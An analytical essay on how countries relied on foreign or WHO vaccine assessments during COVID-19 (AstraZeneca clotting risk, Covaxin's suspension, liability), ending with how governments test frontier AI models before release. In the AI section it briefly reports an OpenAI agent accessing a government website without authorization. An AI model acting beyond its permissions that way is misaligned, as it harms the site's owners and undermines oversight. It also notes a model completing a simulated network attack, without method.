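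This fits the 7 April advice of Britain's vaccination committee, JCVI (2021), which preferred another vaccine for healthy adults under 30 if one was available. In May, with infections falling and other vaccines on the way, the UK government announced that the preference now extended to healthy adults in their thirties. Full Fact's *The risk of vaccination does not rise when Covid-19 becomes scarcer* (2021) corrected some newspapers that had misreported the April figures as showing that TTS becomes more likely when COVID-19 is rare.

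The comparison is crude because it treats one case of TTS as equal to one intensive care admission and ignores both protection after 16 weeks and infections prevented in other people. Most of these simplifications understate the benefit.

Denmark went further than Britain and dropped the AstraZeneca vaccine altogether. The Danish Health Authority's *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* announced the decision in April. The authority broadly agreed with the EMA that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, but Denmark had the epidemic under control, had already vaccinated many older people and had vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna. It still expected to offer everyone aged 16 or over a vaccination by late June. The authority's director, Søren Brostrøm, said that if Denmark were in a violent third outbreak, "I would not hesitate to use the vaccine."

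The European Medicines Agency prepared for such differences. Its *Interim Opinion of the Committee for Medicinal products for Human Use* (2021) kept a single conclusion for the whole EU, that the benefits outweighed the risks for adults, but also broke the figures down by age. Its *Annex to Vaxzevria Art.5.3* (2021) has charts for monthly infection rates of 55, 401 and 886 per 100,000 people, so national authorities could look up the one closest to their own situation.

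Australia changed its vaccine advice twice on similar grounds. On 17 June 2021 its expert committee on immunization, ATAGI (2021), raised from 50 to 60 the age below which it preferred the Pfizer vaccine. Most of Australia had little or no community transmission, and the committee stressed that its advice would be different in other countries.

The Australian Government's *Weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm from COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021) puts the number of TTS cases at 2.7 for every 100,000 people in their fifties who are vaccinated. Vaccinating that many people would prevent 1.4 intensive care admissions at the infection rate of Australia's first wave, 6.5 at the rate of Victoria's second wave and 28 at Europe's rate in January 2021.

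Then an outbreak began in Sydney. By 11 July about 10 in every 100,000 residents had caught the virus, according to ATAGI (2021). The guide's lowest scenario was 29 per 100,000 over 16 weeks, but Sydney's outbreak was only a few weeks old. On 24 July ATAGI (2021) urged all adults in greater Sydney to strongly consider any available vaccine, including AstraZeneca's, citing the growing risk of infection and the shortage of Pfizer doses.

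Australia also found that the foreign estimate of the harm was too low. In April it had used international data that put the risk of TTS at 4 to 6 cases per million first doses. By June its own reports implied a rate of 27 per million for people in their fifties. ATAGI thought Australian doctors were probably detecting more cases because they were watching for them. A side-effect rate measured in one country may not hold in another, because it depends on how well cases are detected.

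### What the pauses did in poorer countries

According to WHO, COVAX had delivered 16.6 million vaccine doses to African countries by April, most of them AstraZeneca's. A government there that stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine, as Denmark did, would often have had no other vaccine to give.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo received 1.7 million doses on 2 March. It held them back after the European suspensions and started vaccinating on 19 April (Reuters, *Congo to lose 1.3m Covid-19 shots after delayed distribution*, 2021). In the first few days it vaccinated 1,265 people in a population of more than 85 million. About three-quarters of the doses went to other countries because the Congo could not use them before they expired in June, according to *DRC to return 1.3M COVAX vaccine doses before expiry* (Jerving, 2021).

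The pause probably accounts for only a small part of the 1.3 million doses returned. UNICEF reported that the Congo had vaccinated 81,910 people by 10 July, or about 1,000 a day. At that pace, launching on delivery instead of 48 days later would have used roughly 48,000 more doses. Health Policy Watch's *Inadequate rollout programs force Africa to donate COVID-19 vaccines to other countries* pointed to high vaccine hesitancy in the country and to weak rollouts in several African states. The pause may have added to the hesitancy, though, in which case its full effect would be larger than this calculation suggests.

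The Congo was wrong to rely on Europe's decision to suspend the vaccine. The possible link to TTS was relevant in Kinshasa, but the suspension was much less so because European governments had other vaccines to use while they investigated.

### Chinese vaccines in older people

WHO's experts had very little trial data on how well the Chinese vaccines worked in older people. WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) of the Sinopharm vaccine drew on a trial whose efficacy analysis included 13,765 people who received the vaccine. Only 209 of them were aged 60 or over, and the placebo group had 206 people of that age. Nobody in either older group caught COVID-19, so the researchers could not calculate the vaccine's efficacy for that age group.

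The Brazilian trial of CoronaVac had 212 vaccinated people aged 60 or over. Two of them fell ill, against four in a similar placebo group. Estimated efficacy was 51.1%, but the confidence interval, from −166.9% to 91.0%, is so wide that the result gives almost no information about efficacy in this age group.

SAGE's working group graded its confidence in the evidence for each claim:

| Claim | Sinopharm | CoronaVac |
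| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevents COVID-19 at ages 18–59 | High | High |
| Low risk of serious side effects at ages 18–59 | Moderate | Moderate |
| Prevents COVID-19 at 60 and over | Low | Moderate |
| Low risk of serious side effects at 60 and over | Very low | Low |

"Very low" confidence in safety meant the data were scarce, not that the vaccine had harmed older people. The South China Morning Post quoted Jin Dong-yan, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, making the same distinction.

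Results from countries already using the vaccines filled some of the gap. In Bahrain, researchers compared Sinopharm vaccination rates among people who tested positive and people who tested negative, and estimated that the vaccine was 91% effective in people aged 60 or over (95% confidence interval: 87% to 94%). WHO's guidance described these results as preliminary and cited them more cautiously, as more than 80%. A study of 10.5 million people in Chile estimated CoronaVac's effectiveness across all ages at 67% against symptomatic disease and 85% against hospitalization. It also found protection in older people, which helps to explain the higher grade. Studies like these are weaker evidence than a large trial because vaccinated people may differ from unvaccinated people in ways that make the vaccine look more effective than it is.

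WHO nevertheless recommended both vaccines for older people. Alejandro Cravioto, SAGE's chair, argued there was no reason to expect Sinopharm's vaccine to behave differently in older people, according to Health Policy Watch's *Chinese Sinopharm vaccine gets WHO green light*. A stronger argument in WHO's guidance is that they are so much more likely to die of COVID-19 that even a less effective vaccine would save many of them.

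According to the Australian guide, at Europe's infection rate of January 2021, a vaccine with 80% efficacy would prevent 733 deaths per 100,000 people aged 80 or over and 10 per 100,000 people in their forties. If it worked only half as well in the older group, it would still prevent more than thirty times as many deaths per 100,000 there as among people in their forties. Limiting the vaccine to the ages with good trial data would have denied it to the people with most to gain.

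The doubts about older people were still justified. In October 2021 SAGE advised a third dose for people aged 60 and over who had received either vaccine, once countries had given two doses to as many people in that age group as possible. According to WHO's updated guidance, SAGE received further data in January 2022 on older adults, booster doses and how long protection lasted. A country that acted on the May listing therefore also had to follow the later advice and find the extra doses.

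### A local annex instead of a full local review

Most poorer countries lacked the staff to review the vaccines themselves, and even a fully staffed agency would have gained little from going through the dossiers again. It would have seen data on the same 209 older people in Sinopharm's trial, and the AstraZeneca trials were too small to reveal TTS.

South Africa had a new local trial, which is harder to produce than a review. The Gates Foundation and other funders had to pay for it. Few countries could have run such a trial for each vaccine and variant.

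They could instead have written a local annex, a short document that adds a country's own circumstances to a foreign assessment. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication produced something close to this for Italy at a science reporter's request. Its *Using Italian data to illustrate the potential harms and benefits* takes the rates of TTS directly from the EMA's assessment and works out the benefits for Italy.

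The Philippines had a fuller version. Its Health Technology Assessment Council, which advises the health department, used WHO's findings and real-world studies in its *Evidence Summary Version 2 for SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine Vero Cell Inactivated CoronaVac* (2021). The council's *Evidence Summary on COVID-19 Vaccine Sinopharm for the prevention of COVID-19* (2021) runs to 50 pages and appeared 80 days after the Philippine regulator authorized the Beijing-made version of that vaccine. An annex for an emergency would have to be much shorter, and a country could write it while waiting for its doses.

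One objection is that many poor countries did not know their own infection rates, or could not have diagnosed TTS in time to treat it. The Australian figures show how much this matters. Two of Australia's 60 patients with TTS died, but suppose that in a country with weaker hospitals every case were fatal. The second column below would then give the deaths caused by the vaccine, again per 100,000 people vaccinated:

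| Age | TTS cases | COVID-19 deaths prevented, low infection rate | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 14 |
| 60–69 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 45 |
| 70–79 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 21.4 | 172 |
| 80 and over | 1.9 | 6.2 | 183.6 | 733 |

Even on this extreme assumption, the vaccine prevents more deaths than it causes in every age group from 60 up at the medium infection rate, and more than ten times as many from age 70. At the low rate, it prevents more deaths than it causes only in people aged 80 or over. A country can therefore decide about its oldest people with only a rough idea of its infection rate, but it needs better data for younger adults because the answer changes more easily for them. The table probably understates the benefit in poorer countries, because it uses Australian and European death rates, and more patients would die where hospitals lack oxygen.

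The Congo's annex in April 2021 could have fitted on one page. The vaccine the country had was AstraZeneca's, and the doses would expire in June. Older people could start at once, as could health workers, who were highly exposed to the virus. The government could have waited to decide about healthy young adults and named an official to collect reports of blood clots.

SABC News' *Congo to start COVID-19 delayed vaccination with AstraZeneca shots* reports that a government task force took more than a month to conclude that the vaccine presented no risks to the population. Starting vaccination was the right decision, but the task force's reason was bad, since regulators had just found a possible link between the vaccine and thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS), a dangerous clotting disorder. If a case of TTS had appeared in Kinshasa the following week, an honest comparison of the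 vaccine's risks and benefits would have been easier to defend.

An annex would need updating more often than the assessment it accompanies, as Australia's reversal after 37 days shows. It also can't reveal an error in the borrowed assessment. A health ministry can't tell from its country's infection rate, however accurate, whether a factory on another continent has contaminated a batch.

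## Correcting a shared decision, and who answers for harm

Suppose 100 countries each inspect a vaccine factory that has a serious defect, and each has a 10% chance of missing it. On average, ten countries miss the defect and let the vaccine in. If all 100 instead rely on one inspection of the same quality, the average is still ten, but there is a 90% chance that no country lets the vaccine in and a 10% chance that all of them do.

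Reliance therefore doesn't make a typical country more likely to receive a bad product. A country whose own inspectors would have missed the defect 60% of the time is much safer relying on the better inspection. But with only one inspection, nobody can catch what it misses. If the countries inspect separately, the ninety that find the defect can warn the other ten. Even three independent inspections would cut the chance that everyone misses it from 10% to 0.1%. Real inspectors read each other's reports and share blind spots, so the gain is smaller, but a second inspection still helps much more than a hundredth.

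Corrections also spread less easily than approvals. A health ministry waiting for doses will look for an approval, but a warning may arrive when the doses are already in clinics. The ministry then has to hear about the problem, work out which vials it affects and find another vaccine.

### Covaxin: two inspections a year apart

Covaxin is the only COVID-19 vaccine whose supply WHO suspended. Its manufacturer, Bharat Biotech of Hyderabad, makes it by growing coronavirus in cells and then killing the virus.

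| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 3 January 2021 | India announces its emergency authorization |
| 1–5 March 2021 | Brazilian inspectors visit the factory and record 29 defects, three of them critical |
| 31 March 2021 | Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, refuses to allow imports |
| 4 June 2021 | Anvisa accepts that the company has fixed the defects and allows limited imports |
| 26 July 2021 | Anvisa suspends that permission because of possible document fraud |
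| 3 November 2021 | WHO lists the vaccine |
| 14–22 March 2022 | WHO inspects the factory |
| 2 April 2022 | WHO announces the suspension of supply through UN buyers |
| 14 July 2022 | WHO tells the company that its plan to correct the problems is inadequate |
| 26 April 2024 | WHO removes the vaccine from its list |

Brazil's health ministry had signed a contract for 20 million doses, so Anvisa sent five inspectors to Hyderabad. Campos (2021), in *Voto nº 99/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA*, describes the most important problems they found:

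- **Potency:** The company set the dose by measuring total protein. It had no specific test for the antigen, the component that triggers immunity, so doses could vary in strength and differ from those in the trial.
- **Inactivation:** The company had not validated the test meant to prove that all the virus was dead. In one production area it also lacked some of the measures needed to bring all the live virus into contact with the chemical that kills it.
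- **Sterility:** It did not take every precaution needed to keep bacteria out of an injectable product.
- **Purity:** It had no adequate way to keep impurities at the level present in the trial doses.

The inspectors objected that the company could not rule out live virus or bacteria in finished doses, though Campos does not report that anyone found either. The company proposed to complete its corrections by July 2021, but the corrections would not have fixed batches it had already made. Anvisa refused to certify the factory and, two days later, refused the import request. Bharat Biotech called the Brazilian findings "a misunderstanding", according to The Quint's *Brazil's Report on Bharat Biotech Plant*.

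Anvisa could not use the Indian regulator's assessment because it never received one. The importer sent India's authorization and claimed it also served as the technical report. Anvisa found no analysis in it, only basic facts about the product and a list of items the company still owed the Indian regulator. The two regulators had a cooperation agreement, but Anvisa had trouble even arranging a meeting.

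By June, Anvisa had changed its mind about the factory. Mota (2021), in *Voto nº 118/2021/SEI/DIRE4/ANVISA*, concludes from new documents that Bharat Biotech had resolved every outstanding manufacturing issue, and he mentions no second visit. The company's Brazilian representative, Precisa Medicamentos, had supplied much of the paperwork.

On 23 July, Bharat Biotech told Anvisa that Precisa no longer represented it, and the Brazilian press reported that some of Precisa's documents might be fraudulent. Anvisa suspended the import permission three days later. It then gave Bharat Biotech access to the files, including those for the factory's certification, and asked whether they were authentic. Anvisa had received no answer by 30 September, according to Campos (2021) in *Voto nº 271/2021/SEI/DIRE5/ANVISA*. In November, he recommended closing the case. These events weakened the basis for the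 June finding, though they don't show that the factory documents were false.

### What WHO checked before listing Covaxin

WHO took from July to November 2021 to decide on Covaxin, its longest review of a COVID-19 vaccine up to then. The vaccine met WHO's standards, and clinical data showed 78% efficacy against COVID-19 of any severity, according to UN News' *Indian COVID-19 vaccine receives WHO approval* (2021). But WHO had assessed the production lines only from documents, and its inspectors first visited them in March 2022, The Wire (2022) reported.

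The Wire attributes this to the pandemic and suggests that WHO inspected no vaccine factories on site in early 2021, but WHO inspectors did visit the Chinese manufacturers. Another likely reason is that Bharat Biotech already made rotavirus and typhoid vaccines that WHO had prequalified, so it qualified for an abridged review without a new inspection.

That shortcut assumes that a company's record with older vaccines is a good guide to how it will make a new one. The assumption was risky here because Bharat Biotech had converted all its existing facilities to Covaxin and was running them continuously to meet the emergency. Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, had also published three critical findings about those production lines. An assessor working from documents could have seen both those findings and Anvisa's later decision that the company had fixed the problems, but would have needed a visit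 to tell which was still accurate.

### What WHO found, and what it told countries

WHO's *Suspension of supply of COVID-19 vaccine (COVAXIN®)* (2022) attributes the suspension to deficiencies in good manufacturing practice, which required upgrades to the process and the facility. The company would stop producing Covaxin for export as a precaution. WHO's assessment so far had not changed the balance of benefits and risks, and its data showed that the vaccine was effective and raised no safety concerns.

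WHO recommended that countries using the vaccine "take action as appropriate" and referred them to its expert advice on continuing vaccination with other products. SABC News' *WHO suspends U.N. supply of Bharat Biotech's Covaxin vaccine for COVID-19* pointed out that WHO did not specify what action would be appropriate.

The company had published its own account the day before. It said it was slowing production because it had completed its supply obligations and expected demand to fall, and that maintenance was overdue after a year of continuous work. It also said that some sophisticated equipment that would have made the process more stringent had been unavailable during the pandemic. *Covaxin production slowed down for facility optimisation* (Sharma, 2022) quotes the company's claim that quality "was never compromised at any point in time".

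WHO later told journalists that the company had made some changes after the listing without submitting them to India's regulator or to WHO for evaluation, according to The Wire's *In WHO Statement, a Clue to Why It Suspended Covaxin Supply* (2022). WHO declined to describe the changes because of confidentiality. An unnamed manufacturing expert speculated that the company might have wanted to raise its yield or use less raw material.

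The company made these undisclosed changes after November, so they cannot be the defects that Anvisa saw in March 2021, and at least part of the problem was new. The rest may have overlapped with Anvisa's findings. The company's remark about missing equipment could refer to work left unfinished since Anvisa's visit, but it could equally refer to ordinary upgrades. Without a list of WHO's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a visit before the listing would have caught the same faults.

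Neeta Sanghi, an expert on pharmaceutical supply chains, told The Wire that suspending a vaccine WHO considered safe and effective didn't seem logical. But WHO could consider the vaccine safe and effective and still suspend it, because data on past recipients show how earlier batches performed, and later batches may differ if a factory changes its process without telling anyone.

Sanghi's other complaint, that WHO should have published the details, is much stronger. By UNICEF's count, 18 countries had given Covaxin emergency approval, and their regulators needed to know whether the problem affected potency or sterility, and which batches came from the altered process. A weak dose might justify an extra vaccination later, but a possibly contaminated one should not be used. Regulators could not tell from the statement which problem they faced.

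India's regulator also gave these countries little help. WHO had sent it the inspection report, but by mid-April the regulator had made no public statement. When the journalist Priyanka Pulla requested the report under India's information law, the regulator replied that no specific information was available. The FDA, by contrast, halted an American trial of Covaxin within days, according to Endpoints News' *Manufacturing problems trigger another clinical hold for troubled Covid-19 vaccine*. That decision was easier because nobody in the United States depended on Covaxin for protection.

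The suspension also affected people who had already had the vaccine. NDTV reported that India's foreign secretary named the suspension among the obstacles to getting other countries to accept Indian vaccination certificates.

WHO almost certainly never lifted the suspension. The company submitted its corrective plan on 16 June 2022, but in August WHO still rated the factory's compliance as "unacceptable" and saw no reason to resume supply. WHO's May 2024 table marks the vaccine as both suspended and delisted but gives no reason for the delisting. Other vaccines also left the list that spring, so the removal may not have been a penalty.

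### The Emergent contamination: a correction that worked

Manufacturing problems at a Baltimore plant led to a much more useful warning in 2021. The plant's owner, the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions, was making the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines there. Early that year, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of the Johnson & Johnson ingredient. Johnson & Johnson's quality checks detected the contamination, and the company had to discard enough ingredient for up to 15 million doses. FDA inspectors found serious failings at the plant in April, and production stopped.

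By then, vaccine ingredient made in Baltimore had reached other countries. Aspen Pharmacare had used some of it to fill vials at its factory in Gqeberha, South Africa. About two million finished doses remained there while the FDA investigated.

On 11 June 2021 the FDA announced that two batches of the ingredient were suitable for use and several others were not. Within two days, South Africa's regulator said it had reviewed the FDA's data and would not release doses made from the unsuitable batches. Canada's regulator rejected about 300,000 doses it had quarantined since April. The EMA recommended that European countries not release vaccine batches made from ingredient produced around the same time as the contaminated batch, even though the contaminated batch was not meant for the European market.

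South Africa was relying on a foreign regulator here as much as the countries that had approved vaccines on WHO's advice did. It had not inspected the Baltimore plant, and testing finished vials in Gqeberha would have been a poor substitute. This case differed from Covaxin because the FDA had identified specific batches, which South African officials could match to doses that had not yet left a warehouse for clinics. The country's regulator did not reach WHO's maturity level 3 until the following year, so this kind of correction doesn't require one of the world's strongest agencies.

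South Africa still lost about two million doses of a single-dose vaccine as its third wave was building, and a shipment of about 300,000 replaced only a small part of them. Richer countries could absorb such a loss more easily. A regulator with no other vaccine has a harder decision about a possibly contaminated batch, because it must weigh the danger of using the batch against the danger of leaving people unvaccinated for another month.

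### A listed vaccine keeps changing

A country that relies on a listing also needs to track the vaccine after it is listed. Under the commitments WHO attached to each listing, manufacturers had to send it monthly safety reports and a fuller review of benefits and risks every six months, as Rodriguez explained in October 2021. They had 15 days to pass on a report of a serious adverse event. They also had to send WHO any complaints about the quality of delivered batches, and data on how well the vaccine worked against new variants and how long it remained stable in storage.

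Meanwhile, companies opened factories, extended shelf lives and redesigned labels. They had made more than 152 changes by October 2021, about one every two days since the first listing. Most were probably routine, and many helped to increase supply. But any of them could mean that the vials arriving in a country no longer matched the product its regulator had approved.

Under WHO's *Post EUL submissions procedure* (2022), a major change to a listed vaccine, such as a new factory or a new supplier of starting materials, needs approval from the regulator of record and then from WHO before UN buyers or COVAX can supply the altered vaccine. For minor and moderate changes, the company needs only that regulator's approval and has a month to notify WHO. A company that fails to meet its commitments can lose its listing.

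The document is dated 30 March 2022, eight days after WHO's inspectors finished at Bharat Biotech, though the listing procedure already required changes to be reported. It also ended the practice of submitting data piece by piece after a listing. This applied to every vaccine listed since 1 November 2021, the first of which was Covaxin.

The weakness of these rules is that they depend on the manufacturer reporting its own changes. If it tells neither its national regulator nor WHO, only an inspection or an odd test result is likely to reveal them. Discovering Covaxin's changes took up to four and a half months after the listing. A country that had relied on WHO's listing could not have found out sooner unless it could afford its own inspectors.

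Shelf life caused more ordinary trouble. When Brazil considered its first request to import Covaxin, India had approved the vaccine for six months in a refrigerator, and some of the batches on offer would have expired within about two months. The import licence named another batch with an expiry date of January 2023, which did not fit a six-month limit. By May 2024, WHO's table gave Covaxin nine months. A longer shelf life saves doses, but nurses need to know whether it applies to vials labelled with an earlier date. Without clear instructions, clinics may throw away good vaccine or use expired doses.

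### Donated doses

In 2021, rich countries began to donate vaccine they had bought for themselves, including much of their AstraZeneca supply. This created a surprising amount of work for regulators, because a country might have approved the Serum Institute's version in February and then receive AstraZeneca's own version from a European donor, made in a different factory and with different packaging and labels. In October 2021, Rodriguez listed the regulators of record as those of the EU, Canada, South Korea, Japan and Australia for AstraZeneca's own version, and India's for the Serum Institute's.

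By then, regulators had used reliance to issue more than 500 approvals for donated AstraZeneca doses. Few of those decisions could have involved or needed a new look at the science. An official had to confirm that the factory was on WHO's list, that the label was usable and that the doses would last long enough. Many doses would have expired before a full national review of each shipment ended.

Many donated doses arrived close to their expiry dates. Malawi received 102,000 AstraZeneca doses through the African Union on 26 March 2021, and they expired on 13 April. A regulator that took seven days to decide would have left eleven days to distribute the doses and find people to take them. Malawi used about 80% of the doses and publicly burned most of the rest in May, partly to reassure people that clinics were not giving them expired vaccine.

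In November 2021, COVAX and its African partners complained that most vaccine donations so far had come with little notice and short shelf lives. They asked donors for at least ten weeks of remaining shelf life on arrival and four weeks' notice. A UNICEF official said poorer countries still turned down more than 100 million doses that December, mainly because of their expiry dates.

A short expiry date pressures a regulator to approve quickly and leaves it less time to learn of a problem and respond. If a donor's regulator discovers a faulty batch three weeks after sending it, the recipient may already have used every vial. Donors could have reduced this risk by sending doses earlier, but recipients could do little except refuse them.

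### Who was responsible

Each state made its own authorization decision, so a government that relied on a WHO listing remained legally responsible for the result. If criticized, WHO could always answer that the country had chosen to use the list.

WHO itself was largely immune from suit in national courts. The 2022 version of its listing procedure states that WHO officials and experts, including assessors and inspectors, have privileges and immunities under a 1947 UN convention and other laws, and nothing in the procedure waives them. The procedure includes a dispute process for manufacturers, but none for a country that relied on a mistaken listing or a patient harmed by the product.

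The immunity is reasonable because without it, an expert who advised WHO on a vaccine used in 150 countries might face lawsuits in all of them, and many experts would refuse the work. But immunity makes it more important that WHO explain its decisions publicly, because courts cannot make it do so. With Covaxin, WHO had legal protection and also kept its inspectors' findings confidential, even from the countries using the vaccine, which had to answer their citizens' questions without them.

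Manufacturers also protected themselves. COVAX required each participating government to indemnify the companies, and the same demand kept the American vaccines out of India. Under an indemnity, an injured person can still sue the manufacturer, but the government pays the company's costs and any damages. The companies argued that they were selling new products to hundreds of millions of people after short trials, and that ordinary insurance could not cover the risk.

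A poor country might be unable to pay such claims, and its citizens might be unable to bring them. In February 2021 WHO therefore announced a no-fault compensation programme for the 92 economies that could receive donor-supported vaccines through COVAX. "No-fault" means that applicants did not have to prove that anybody had made a mistake. The main terms were these:

- It covered death or permanent impairment associated with a vaccine that COVAX had supplied, or with the way a health worker gave it.
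- Applicants needed supporting evidence from a health professional, but paid no fee and did not have to go to court.
- A successful applicant received a lump sum, which depended on the severity of the harm and the country's GDP per person.
- Accepting the money settled all claims over the injury.
- A small charge on each donor-funded dose provided the initial money, and a private claims company ran the programme.

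Applications opened on 31 March 2021. The programme initially covered vaccines that COVAX distributed up to 30 June 2022, and this period was later extended. COVAX closed at the end of 2023.

The programme was better than leaving each injured person to sue, but it had large gaps. A person with a serious illness that left no permanent impairment got nothing. The programme also did not cover vaccines that governments had bought directly, even if WHO had listed them. Press reports in April 2022 said that Bharat Biotech was not supplying COVAX, so somebody harmed by Covaxin would probably have had no claim under it.

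The requirement for medical evidence created another difficulty. In a district hospital that could not count platelets, doctors might record a death from the clotting disorder as an ordinary stroke. The family would then have had no reason to apply, and the low number of claims would have made the vaccine look safer than it was.

### Was it fair to make states liable?

Critics can reasonably object that governments took on liability for a judgement they could not check. Many had neither the reviewers to study a dossier nor the bargaining power to refuse an indemnity, and WHO, which had made the judgement, was immune from lawsuits.

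The objection is weaker for side effects that a competent review could not have prevented, such as the clotting disorder. A country that spent six months on its own review would have faced nearly the same bill per million doses, as well as the deaths caused by the delay. The government also received most of the benefit of vaccination, so it is fair for the public to compensate the few people injured. In the countries least able to pay, the compensation programme moved much of that cost to donors.

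Factory faults are different because the manufacturer controls the process, knows when it changes and can often prevent the harm. A relying state may learn of the fault only months later, from a WHO announcement. An indemnity that covers such faults gives the manufacturer, the party best able to prevent them, less financial reason to do so.

The threat of losing UN sales is then the main remaining pressure on the company. That pressure was weak in Covaxin's case, because by April 2022 Bharat Biotech already expected demand to fall.

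The indemnities would have been fairer to states if they had excluded harm from production changes that the manufacturer had failed to report. A company can easily meet that condition by telling its regulator what it has changed. Some manufacturers might have refused to sell on those terms in early 2021, when every government wanted doses. Because COVAX was negotiating for many countries, it had a better chance of winning the exclusion than any of its poorer members alone.

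## Frontier AI releases that reach countries before national review

In 2021 a vaccine could not legally reach a country's clinics until the government had allowed it in, even if only by issuing an import permit. Most governments have no such step for a frontier AI model. A company in San Francisco can launch an online service and have users in dozens of countries the same day. A model can also affect other countries without being released to the public. If it can find flaws in a common web browser and an attacker obtains it, everyone who runs that browser is at risk, including people in countries where nobody has access to the model.

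### What a government may have to decide

Around the time of a release, a government may have to decide:

- whether public bodies may use the model, and with which data
- whether to warn banks, power companies and other infrastructure operators, and what to tell them to fix first
- whether to ask or require the developer to put conditions on access, such as limiting the model to vetted organizations
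- whether to keep the model off the national market

Issuing a warning requires the least evidence, because a mistaken one mostly wastes staff time. During a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a British minister said that many basic precautions also make the new models less effective as weapons, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So a bank that patched its software after an exaggerated warning would still have done something useful. An unnecessary ban does much more harm, because the people who defend computer networks lose a tool that attackers abroad may keep.

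Refusing a model can harm a public body, and so can adopting one. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. If a government waited a year for its own review, someone else could find such flaws first.

Refusing a model also gives a government only limited protection, because a model can cause problems for a government that has not adopted it. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* describes a speech in which Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned an incident in Australia involving an OpenAI agent. The agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, had accessed information on a government website without authorization.

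### Who can test a model before release

Three governments have the clearest routes to early access:

| Government | Who tests | On what basis | Power over a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements with developers | The institute has none |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Voluntary agreements, plus a voluntary preview under an order of June 2026 | Export controls, which can cut off foreign users |
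| EU | AI Office, or experts it appoints | The AI Act | Can restrict access to the EU market and impose fines |

The British institute was founded in 2023 and had about 100 employees in May 2026, many of them from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When it finds a problem, it tells the developer, which tries to fix it. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, says the institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and claims that governments, companies and researchers depend on the results.

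The institute sees models early because developers have agreed to show them, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes. A developer can therefore decline. In the June debate, a member of the Lords asked for a legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister did not offer one, saying that each sector's regulators were best placed to deal with the risks there.

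The United States uses agreements too, and Google, Microsoft and xAI have accepted pre-release reviews. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. But several leading developers are American, so the US government can give them orders that the British government cannot.

State law adds little restraint on releases. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, describes a California act that requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and report critical incidents. The act does not forbid the release of a model with such risks, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

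The EU has the strongest powers on paper. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission's AI Office demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses access for an evaluation risks a fine. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, must also complete a full assessment of systemic risks two weeks before they put a model on the EU market.

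These powers are least certain for a model that is not on that market. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that its developer blocked in the EU but somebody used to hack systems there. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute helps companies fix the flaws they show it, but the AI Office could use the same flaws to build a case for a fine.

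Most other governments have less capacity to review frontier AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), used public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

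According to the report, its results are not a ranking and should not be applied to countries outside the sample. Public information also might not include a government's confidential arrangements with developers. Still, an AI ministry is much easier to set up than a team that can test a frontier model, and even a country with such a team needs the developer to give it access to the model.

The testing bodies cooperate through a network that has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes an early joint test from before the name change. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three scientific benchmarks, including one on primary-school mathematics, on Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B. They wanted to compare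 methods, so the results did not give other governments a safety verdict they could act on.

The AI Security Institute and its American counterpart came closer to that when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They published their evaluation in November 2024.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a government can test one without asking permission, and no foreign government can switch off its copy. RUSI expects limits on American models to push more countries towards open models, and notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a Chinese open model. These governments would still need people who can test the models, and they could not recall a dangerous one after its release.

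### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual skill at computer security. The company said it had used the model to find thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose not to release the model publicly. It gave selected technology and security companies access through Project Glasswing so they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

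The British institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test Mythos Preview, and it published its results the same month. The model was the first to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Independent results mattered because sceptics could dismiss Anthropic's claims as publicity for a product it wanted to sell. CMS cited the British results as a reason to take those claims seriously.

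Financial authorities moved within days. Reuters reported on 10 April that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had called a meeting with major Wall Street banks about the model. Two days later, the Financial Times reported that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury were in urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. They planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within two weeks, according to a Reuters story published by ARY News, *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model* (2026).

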